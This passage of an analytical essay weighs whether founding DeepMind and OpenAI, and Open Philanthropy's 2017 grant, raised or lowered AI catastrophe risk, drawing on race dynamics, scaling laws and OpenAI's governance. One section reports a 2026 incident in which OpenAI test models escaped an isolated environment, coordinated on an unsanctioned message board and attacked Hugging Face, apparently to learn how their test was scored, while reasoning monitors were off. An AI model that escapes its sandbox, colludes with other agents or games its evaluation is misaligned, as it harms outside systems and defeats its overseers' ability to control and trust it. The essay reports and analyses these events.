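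The sale also did much to bring about OpenAI, the rival that ended DeepMind's lead. Musk remained bitter about his failed bid and was alarmed when Page told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Tallinn told Manifold that Hassabis's strategy stopped working once OpenAI, and later Anthropic and xAI, existed. Researchers and ideas move between these companies, so none of them gets far ahead, and a company that stopped on its own would simply drop out of the race.

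Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The reviewer is not convinced, since much of Mallaby's own evidence points to the personal motives of Musk and Altman, and regards competition with China as mostly an excuse. If a race was inevitable, DeepMind's founders did little harm by provoking one, but their plan for avoiding it had no real chance. If it could have been avoided, their plan was reasonable, but they helped to wreck it.

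### Geoffrey Irving and the push for language models

DeepMind lost its lead partly because it misjudged which research would matter. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, describes this in *What just happened?*. He worked on its technical AGI safety team, one of two small teams that Legg had recently founded. The other, the secretive AGI team, trained AI systems to control virtual bodies in simulated worlds. Some of Ngo's friends nicknamed it the "danger team". Legg seemed somewhat sidelined, and Hassabis held almost all the executive power.

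The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that an AI would need a body, real or simulated, to become generally intelligent. The most senior scientists had strong views about which algorithms would matter, and the company paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. In 2019 Jan Leike, another safety researcher, argued in a talk to the safety team that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo remembers almost nobody at DeepMind outside that team, except Legg, sympathizing with this view.

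Geoffrey Irving changed the company's direction. At OpenAI, he had worked on ways for humans to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. When he arrived at DeepMind, he knew but couldn't say outright that OpenAI had already built, and not released, models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. In a passage that Ngo quotes, Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind" and that his message to his new colleagues was to up their game.

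Irving also reproduced a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". Hassabis thought language was of limited value to an AI with no experience of the world. Irving replied that human writing contains the knowledge of people who have that experience, so a model can learn much of it from text. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others later took over the scaling, while Irving led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback.

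Mallaby and Ngo agree on Irving's role. Mallaby presents it as part of how DeepMind realized that a race had started without it, while Ngo gives it as one of his main examples of alignment researchers speeding up capabilities. The people involved had safety reasons for the work. They argued that good safety research needed larger models, and that language models were a safer route to AGI than DeepMind's usual approach of training agents by reinforcement learning.

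The second argument had some merit. For a while DeepMind's AGI team was developing a huge game world called Gaia, in which agents would learn by repeating parts of evolution, including hunting and eating each other. A model trained to predict human writing sounds like a better starting point. Ngo grants that the argument may have been sound at the time, but thinks people were more likely looking for reasons to do what they already wanted to do. His evidence is that the same researchers then added reinforcement learning, which they were supposed to fear, to their language models.

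This proves less about their sincerity than Ngo suggests. A researcher could consistently prefer a language model with a little reinforcement learning on top to an agent trained by reinforcement learning from the start. Ngo's point about the effect is stronger. Language models turned out to be the bottleneck in AI progress, so anyone who sped them up also sped up AI in general, whatever they believed about the alternatives.

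Irving's warning probably gained DeepMind months, perhaps a year, rather than the several years that its earlier indifference might suggest. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the same year Gopher began, and DeepMind's leaders could hardly have ignored it. Gopher was also a way of catching up, so it affected the timing of the most powerful AI mainly by increasing the pressure on OpenAI. But by then DeepMind could no longer hope for the comfortable lead that was supposed to justify building AI.

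### What might have happened without DeepMind

Without DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg would probably have stayed in universities, with much less computing power and more trouble getting support for work on general intelligence, but perhaps not for long. In the early 2010s large technology companies began recruiting academics who worked on neural networks, and Google set up Google Brain before it bought DeepMind. By the time of the sale, Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted the company, and Thiel had already decided that the field was too mainstream for him.

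All this suggests that big companies would have been funding ambitious AI research by about 2014 even without DeepMind. If so, the founders brought that work forward by perhaps two or three years for themselves and the people they hired, and by less for the field as a whole. Google would have invested in this research without them, though perhaps with less interest in general intelligence.

Because DeepMind misjudged language models, its direct contribution to accelerating AI also looks smaller. The chatbots that set off the investment boom came from a line of research that its leaders had neglected for years. Much of DeepMind's work in its first decade therefore did not lead directly to those chatbots. But DeepMind made general intelligence a respectable goal and trained people who could take their skills elsewhere. Several of its top researchers have since left for competing labs, according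 to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

OpenAI's effect could outweigh all of this. If Musk and Altman would not have founded OpenAI if Google had not owned DeepMind, then DeepMind's *m* (the acceleration) also includes every month by which OpenAI brought powerful AI forward. Those months are also part of OpenAI's own *m*, so a total across the six cases should count them only once.

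### Benefits that count and benefits that don't

DeepMind's most famous achievement is the AI system AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that had been open for fifty years and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Hassabis and Manyika 2026, introduction). If AlphaFold leads to new medicines, it is a large benefit by Bostrom's standard of what is best for people now alive. But it does little to reduce catastrophic risk, because knowing the shape of a protein doesn't help anybody control a superintelligence.

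AlphaFold might count in one indirect way. Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that he would rather hand decisions to AI systems that make predictions about chemistry or biology and have no idea that humans exist. If AlphaFold had drawn the industry's effort towards such systems and away from general ones, it would have lowered the risk. There is little sign of this shift at Google, which now puts much of its effort into its general-purpose Gemini models.

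The case for the safety team is stronger. Legg set it up when hardly any company had one, and it had trouble recruiting because its members took AGI more seriously than most researchers did. It mainly hired people without a conventional machine learning background, who might otherwise have struggled to get into a leading AI lab. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that such teams were not just for show, since AI companies funded them well and let them study the latest models.

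The team still exists. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects people to see problems coming. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah thinks researchers can already make progress on the underlying problems, such as overseeing systems more capable than humans. Wiblin objected that success with present models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones. If Shah is right, years of practice on real models could add a good deal to *b*, the safety gains, though some of that work would have happened at other companies anyway.

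It is harder to credit DeepMind with making Google more careful. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind* news page. A late report is far less serious than a catastrophe, but publishing one on time is also much easier than halting development when competitors are close behind.

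The founders' remaining hope was that one of them would be in charge when the most important decisions came. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He told staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai wrote in his own memo that "we have to accelerate all this work". Hassabis had founded the lab partly so that he could decide when to stop. He no longer runs it, though he can still advise Google to pause, and his advice may carry weight.

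## The founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, about three months after his blog posts on superhuman AI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

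Altman was arguing from replaceability. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, a new laboratory can only change who builds it. But even if AI is certain to arrive eventually, another competitor can make it arrive years sooner. Most of the later dispute is about timing, which Altman's email doesn't discuss.

### A counterweight to Google

In June Altman proposed a group of seven to ten researchers who would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the best use wasn't obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He also had a letter on regulation, but preferred to release it once the laboratory was running. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

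In an email from that November, which OpenAI has published, Altman described another safeguard, a bylaw that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the founders' press release of 11 December 2015, which described a nonprofit that had no need to make money, would encourage its researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, so the world needed a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The plan avoided what had gone wrong at DeepMind, because a nonprofit has no shareholders from whom Google could buy it.

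The founders also announced that donors had committed $1 billion. Musk had pressed for that number because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't. In the end Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and everyone else together gave it just over $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). The total was about a seventh of the promised sum, a shortfall that mattered a great deal later.

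OpenAI competed with DeepMind from its first day. Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought DeepMind probably had a more than 10% chance of succeeding within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

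That rule is sensible for a car company, but it works against somebody who thinks that rushing makes AI dangerous, because a laboratory that overestimates its rivals will hurry and give them a reason to hurry too. DeepMind was also much less of a threat than Musk supposed, and would spend the next few years neglecting language models. Musk could hardly have known this in 2016, but the case for a counterweight depended on how close Google was.

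### What the critics predicted

Scott Alexander replied to the announcement six days later, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He described a race between Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test one for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good does open research and publishes everything short of the finished machine, Dr. Amoral can download that work and turn on the machine while Dr. Good is still testing.

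Alexander accepted that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, publishing the research keeps any one company from becoming too powerful. But he argued that if AI improves suddenly or is hard to control, publishing removes the time for testing. He thought even a world run by Google would be far less bad than extinction, so the founders needed a much stronger case for openness than they had made.

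Not everyone who worried about AI risk agreed with him. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, noted disagreement over openness both inside and outside the safety community. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, which makes a lone Dr. Amoral less plausible. Bostrom took a position in between. In the abstract of his paper, quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), he favours openness about safety measures and goals but warns that openness about source code and science could tighten the race.

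Alexander's essay had reached the founders by 2 January 2016, when Musk forwarded an email that cited it and warned that the open approach might raise the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was right in the short and perhaps medium term, for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

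Within three weeks of the launch, the founders had privately accepted Alexander's main objection, even though Altman had just told an interviewer that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. They were partly open about this reservation. In March, co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology.

No careless stranger has downloaded OpenAI's work and built a superintelligence, which was the disaster Alexander feared. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and sold access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. Hibbard was also right about computing power. Alexander's example of a sudden takeoff was a machine that went from the intelligence of a cow to superhuman mathematics in a month, but AI has so far improved over years. A sudden jump may still come, as some formerly sceptical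 researchers now think. Alexander also reported that people in the field had described a competition that was already heating up, with everyone too rushed to be careful, and that description holds up very well.

Becoming secretive weakened Dr. Amoral, but it also weakened the argument that OpenAI would spread power more widely, a drawback the founders didn't discuss. A laboratory that keeps its science to itself concentrates power as Google does. Having two such companies may be better than having one, but the founders had said they would distribute power more widely than that.

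In April 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued more broadly that DeepMind, with a comfortable lead, could have stopped to check its work before doing anything really dangerous. Hoffman thought a credible competitor would remove that opportunity, however dangerous DeepMind already was. By sharing its results, he argued, OpenAI would also help others catch up, including some who cared less about safety.

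Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money, attention and talented people away from long-term safety research.

His less favoured scenario happened. OpenAI's work was highly relevant, and DeepMind lost its lead. His fear about money was mostly mistaken, since Open Philanthropy spent $55 million on a single new policy centre in Washington two years later. He was closer to the truth about attention, because he expected a company that builds AI to dominate the public image of AI safety, and one now does for many people.

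Commenters on Hoffman's essay objected that he had misidentified the cause of the race. One pointed out that Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were older than OpenAI and no less serious. Another, Andrew Schreiber, argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo had done far more to start the race. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, which alarmed governments across East Asia. These are good objections to the claim that OpenAI started the race, but they are much weaker against the claim that it sped up language models, which hardly anyone in 2017 saw as the main route to general AI.

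### The charity runs short of money

OpenAI's leaders soon decided that a charity could not pay for what they wanted to do. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wrote that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000.

The founders spent that summer negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and said he would "unequivocally" have control at first. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" by Hassabis, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk broke off the talks. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and the next day he argued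 that attaching it to Tesla was its only hope. He left the board that February.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, made the critics' argument from inside the group. He told Musk that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google that kept publishing its research might "be making things worse", because Google could immediately copy every advance and apply it on a larger scale. On this view, an underfunded OpenAI was accelerating the company it had set out to restrain. But Karpathy's solution was more money, and a richer OpenAI would accelerate AI development more directly.

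In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer, so OpenAI, which had begun as an alternative to a technology giant, was now relying on another one. The two companies already had a relationship. In 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk replied that the offer made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotional terms.

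Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had put in $38 million and accused Altman and Brockman of shifting to moneymaking behind his back. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The case did, however, make the emails public. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

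### Larger models for the sake of safety

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI probably accelerated AI development most by deciding to build much bigger language models. Alec Radford and Sutskever were mainly responsible for GPT-1 in 2018. According to *What just happened?*, Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, then pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and GPT-3, largely on the grounds that this would help alignment research.

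The idea was that people could teach a model their values by giving it feedback in ordinary language, but only if the model understood language well enough. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* Ngo quotes, that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, told Mallaby that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger". Paul Christiano, the most influential alignment researcher there, opposed the strategy internally, as Ngo understands it.

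Amodei is right that a safety method that depends on understanding instructions can't be tested on a model that doesn't understand them. But this doesn't establish how much larger the model has to be, or why the researchers must be the first to build it. They could have waited for someone else to build a large model and studied that. Waiting would have delayed the safety work without bringing the danger any closer.

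Amodei then led the effort to scale GPT-3's training to 10,000 specialised processors. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. That reason concerns who builds AI more than what anyone learns from it, and it is strongest if Chinese developers were close behind and would not copy what they saw.

In January 2020, between the two models, Amodei and nine colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured how well models of many sizes predicted text and found that the error, called the loss, fell smoothly as a power of the computing used in training:

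**loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05**

Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. The gain is small for the price, but the same rule held over many orders of magnitude. A company could use it to estimate how good a larger model would be before paying for it, so training one began to look like an ordinary investment rather than a risky experiment.

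Ngo writes that the paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. He originally also criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold it back, but retracted that charge after seeing further evidence. The retraction concerns Amodei's conduct, not the paper's effect. The paper surely encouraged investment, though it also warned people outside the companies about what was coming. Ngo is unsure what to conclude, because he is inclined to favour scientific communication.

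Altman later offered a different safety reason for speed. Ngo remembers him arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang, because the advances would arrive while computers were still scarce. But Altman then planned to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, but someone seriously trying to reduce an overhang would not want to add more hardware.

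### The board's authority fails its test

Until 2025 the founders' main safeguard was the nonprofit board, which had full control of the company and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. OpenAI's 2018 Charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

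The episode doesn't prove that the staff would have rebelled against a well-argued safety decision, because the directors explained themselves poorly and didn't say that any model was dangerous. But it exposed a weakness that no bylaw could fix, since most of an AI company's value is in its people and its computers. If the people can leave together for a company that has the computers, a board that fires the chief executive may be left controlling very little. The firing might then speed up AI by moving the work to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would oversee it.

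In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the nonprofit into a minority shareholder that would give money to causes such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, would not allow this without major changes. In *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer explains what replaced the plan.

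The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, though two-thirds of the other investors can also do so. The directors must put the mission ahead of profit on safety and security matters. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.

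Whitmer calls this better than the 2024 proposal but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The old structure implied that once OpenAI had built AGI, the nonprofit alone would govern it and Microsoft's licence would end. Now the company can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032.

The committee has used some of its power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had resisted. The campaign also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help it oversee the company, and at the time Kolter was the only director who did not sit on both boards.

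In September 2026 Christiano became the second, and the OpenAI Foundation also put him on the safety committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and says that the industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to make that risk acceptable. For most of his career Christiano had argued that AI would improve gradually. He now thinks that once AI can do all AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Ngo objected to the appointment. He thinks people affiliated with OpenAI, himself included, have tended to stop speaking honestly about the company.

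### A break-in and a shelved model

The committee's power over releases would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious incident. In July 2026, unreleased models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the independent evaluator METR in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

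OpenAI had several chances to stop this. According to the timeline in Not For Private Gain, agents started using the message board on 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and restarted the tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

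California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of endangering the public and misleading it about safety, and alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

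No court has ruled on these allegations. The state is suing both the company and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is supposed to keep the company safe.

In its defense, OpenAI can point to its decision to cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Few companies voluntarily give up a flagship product, and OpenAI did so with competitors close behind. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

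Cancelling a release protects customers and gives the company a reason to fix the problem, but it does less about dangers that arise during training or testing, which is when the July break-in happened. OpenAI had also slowed some training after the break-in, but it restarted its largest run on 28 August. The break-in and the shelved model are little evidence of whether OpenAI's founding helped or harmed AI safety without a comparison to what another leading company would have done. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

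### Who would have led without OpenAI

The argument that founding OpenAI backfired is that without it, Google would have led by a wide margin and moved more slowly. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, in 2017, and by Sutskever's estimate Google Brain had more than 150 times as many processors as OpenAI. But on this account Google lacked the conviction to scale up language models, and DeepMind needed Irving to arrive from OpenAI before it began a large one. OpenAI showed that scaling worked, published the rule for predicting the gains, and set off the investment boom by launching ChatGPT. It also trained the staff who left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic.

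Critics need to assume that this slower period would have lasted a good while. Hao goes further and argues that only OpenAI could have produced large language models on this scale. Ngo thinks she underrates the falling price of computing, which would have let somebody else build them later. If that price halves every two years, a developer willing to spend only a tenth as much as OpenAI could train the same model a little under seven years later, and one willing to spend half as much could do so two years later.

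If lost time adds risk, a careless leader who arrives three years later may still be safer, because everyone else has three more years to prepare. Critics can therefore make their case without assuming that Google would have been more careful. Hoffman's version depends on Google being careful, because in it DeepMind uses its lead to stop and check. By 2017, DeepMind's founders no longer had the authority to make Google stop.

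The best case for a positive sign assumes instead that another company would have scaled language models within a year anyway, so OpenAI changed the date very little. Google Brain already had people working on language, and Facebook and Chinese companies had money and talent. But Google might have developed powerful AI quietly for its own products, whereas OpenAI put AI in front of the public and politicians while it was still weak. OpenAI also employed many of the early alignment researchers, and its charitable status gave two attorneys general authority over it that they would not have had over Google.

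If *r* is 0.05 percentage points of risk a month, as in the earlier example, three years of acceleration would add 1.8 points and six months would add 0.3. OpenAI's safety gains would have to be six times as large to offset the longer speed-up. The defence is therefore much easier to make if somebody else was close behind. But in that case OpenAI would also deserve less credit for its safety work, since Google would soon have needed ways to make its own chatbot follow instructions and might well have hired the same researchers to find them.

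The legal safeguards are harder to replace, since no other likely leader was controlled by a charity. Their value depends on whether the safety committee would block a model worth tens of billions of dollars, and whether staff and investors would accept its decision.

The best argument the founders gave for OpenAI was that Hassabis or Google might otherwise end up in sole control of AGI. A permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe on most definitions, so preventing one belongs in *b* along with the technical work. OpenAI has clearly made it less likely that Google alone will control AGI. For that to outweigh the acceleration, a Google monopoly must have been likely and very bad, and several companies racing must be safer than one company with time to spare. Alexander doubted this in 2015, when OpenAI still planned to give its research away.

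## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. This is the easiest of the six cases to score because at the time Open Philanthropy published its reasons, its conflicts of interest, and the questions it would ask before renewing the grant.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted

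In its published rationale, Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and above all from the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". If OpenAI went on to build very powerful AI, someone worried about catastrophe would already have spent years on its board. A donor who wants influence should get it early, because a small laboratory that is short of money has much more reason to listen to a donor than one with billions from investors.

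Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, has pointed out that Open Philanthropy did not justify the grant as a way to help OpenAI build AI faster, although critics sometimes describe it that way. He is right about the main argument, which concerned the partnership with OpenAI. But Open Philanthropy also wrote that general support for OpenAI was likely to be beneficial on its own, so it expected both the money and the partnership to do good.

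It also recorded a past disagreement over the founders' emphasis, when OpenAI launched, on distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy had thought this might be a good way to reduce risk, or a bad one if some breakthroughs had to stay secret. By 2017 it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". The founders' private emails support this, because they show that the founders had accepted the case for secrecy within weeks of the launch.

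Open Philanthropy had considerable conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which let readers discount its judgement but didn't give them an independent one. In its defence, very few people in early 2017 understood both the technology and the arguments about catastrophe, and most of them knew each other. The friendships also gave a donor some reason to expect OpenAI to listen.

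### The missing review

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal. Its two key questions were whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks from advanced AI" and whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI to become one.

Only the question about involvement addresses the effect of the grant. OpenAI might be harmful overall even if a good director reduced the harm, or beneficial for reasons unrelated to its donors.

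Open Philanthropy appears never to have published a review of either kind. Someone who searched its website and then asked publicly whether one existed received only a guess about why the grant had ended. That person found no later grants to OpenAI in Open Philanthropy's database and concluded that OpenAI had failed the test. The lack of a renewal is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. By 2020 OpenAI had $1 billion from Microsoft, so another $10 million a year would have bought very little influence, even if Open Philanthropy had admired the laboratory.

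A review of the grant written in 2020 would have been unusually valuable because it could not have been influenced by ChatGPT or the board crisis of 2023, which everyone who judges the grant now knows about.

Open Philanthropy may have had a legal reason for its silence. Directors generally have to keep a company's business confidential, so Karnofsky's board seat gave him good information but limited what he could publish. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reportedly said that the grant had led to positive changes at OpenAI but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. That account is second-hand, and even if it is accurate, outsiders can't check whether the changes were large or would have happened without the grant.

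### How much the money mattered

Open Philanthropy made three gifts of $10 million each to OpenAI between 2017 and 2019, according to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy*. Critics have said that OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, supposedly a quarter of its functional expenses. If so, each gift equaled about a third of OpenAI's spending that year.

The tax filings summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* support that conclusion. OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, so $10 million was 35% of its spending. The cloud bill would be about 28% of spending rather than a quarter, but the gift was still larger than the bill.

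The grant made up 22.5% of the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. ProPublica's figures for those years add up to about $133 million, close to the total in the OpenAI blog post that Fortune reported on. The grant would have been only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders announced in 2015, but most of that money never arrived. Elon Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), so Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths as much as OpenAI's best-known backer.

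This doesn't show that OpenAI would have been a fifth smaller without the grant. The most informed reply was almost certainly from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. Writing as one of the people who had made it, he said he had reread messages from 2016 and talked with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". OpenAI was already fifteen months old when it got the money. He also claimed that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have created its for-profit arm and raised money from investors somewhat sooner. Other early donors might also have given more.

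He remembered Altman's attitude as relaxed, closer to an invitation to take part than a plea for money. He hoped that taking part had slowed AI down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped it up. It could have slowed AI down, for example, by delaying when OpenAI had to turn to Microsoft.

A critic answered that frontier research is unpredictable, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of yielding an impressive model. The $133 million that donors actually gave pays for 133 draws and a 74% chance of at least one success:

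1 − 0.99^133 ≈ 0.74

Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, the chance falls to 64%. If OpenAI could have drawn on the full $1 billion, the chance is nearly 100% with or without the grant. The grant's importance depends on how much other money was available. The reply attributed to Moskovitz mentions the original donors' pledges as a reserve, but so little of that money arrived that it is hard to count it as one.

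He had a better answer from his experience on the board of Vicarious, the AI company in which Musk had also invested. Vicarious kept raising money because each time some investor liked its story and saw modest progress. A laboratory with OpenAI's staff could have raised $30 million without a spectacular model if investors were willing to bet on its researchers, perhaps at a lower valuation.

### The break-even calculation

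OpenAI's accounts roughly show how soon it would have needed that other money. It had net assets of $7.1 million at the end of 2017, so with the same spending but without the first $10 million, it would have been $2.9 million short. At the end of 2018, without the first two gifts, it would have been $17.8 million short. OpenAI was then spending $4.3 million a month, so it would have had to raise money or cut back about four months earlier than it did.

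The last gift mattered less because it came in the year Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and because the nonprofit still had $18.6 million in net assets at the end of 2022, more than the amount of the gift.

In the formula *r* × *m* − *b*, the grant lowers the risk if its safety gains, *b*, are larger than *r* × *m*. The table shows how large those gains had to be if *r* is 0.05 points a month, as in the earlier worked example, or 0.57 points, as derived from Greenblatt's estimates.

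| What happens without the grant | Acceleration due to the grant (*m*) | Gain needed at *r* = 0.05 | Gain needed at *r* = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other money comes, and AI arrives three days later | 0.1 months | 0.005 points | 0.057 points |
| AI arrives one month later | 1 month | 0.05 points | 0.57 points |
| AI arrives four months later | 4 months | 0.2 points | 2.3 points |

A gain of 0.005 percentage points is a 1 in 20,000 reduction in the chance of catastrophe, which one director might achieve by changing one important decision. A gain of 2.3 points is a lot to expect from a single vote.

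The four-month row probably overstates the effect of the money, because it assumes that nobody would have replaced any of the grant and that every month OpenAI lost would have delayed the whole industry by a month. The grant was also far too small to pay for the models that later set off the boom. Fortune quotes an email in which Musk told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The money mostly kept a small laboratory going until it could attract that kind of investment, which it might well have done anyway. Even a small *m* has to be offset by some *b*, which depended on the board seat being useful.

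### The board seat after 2017

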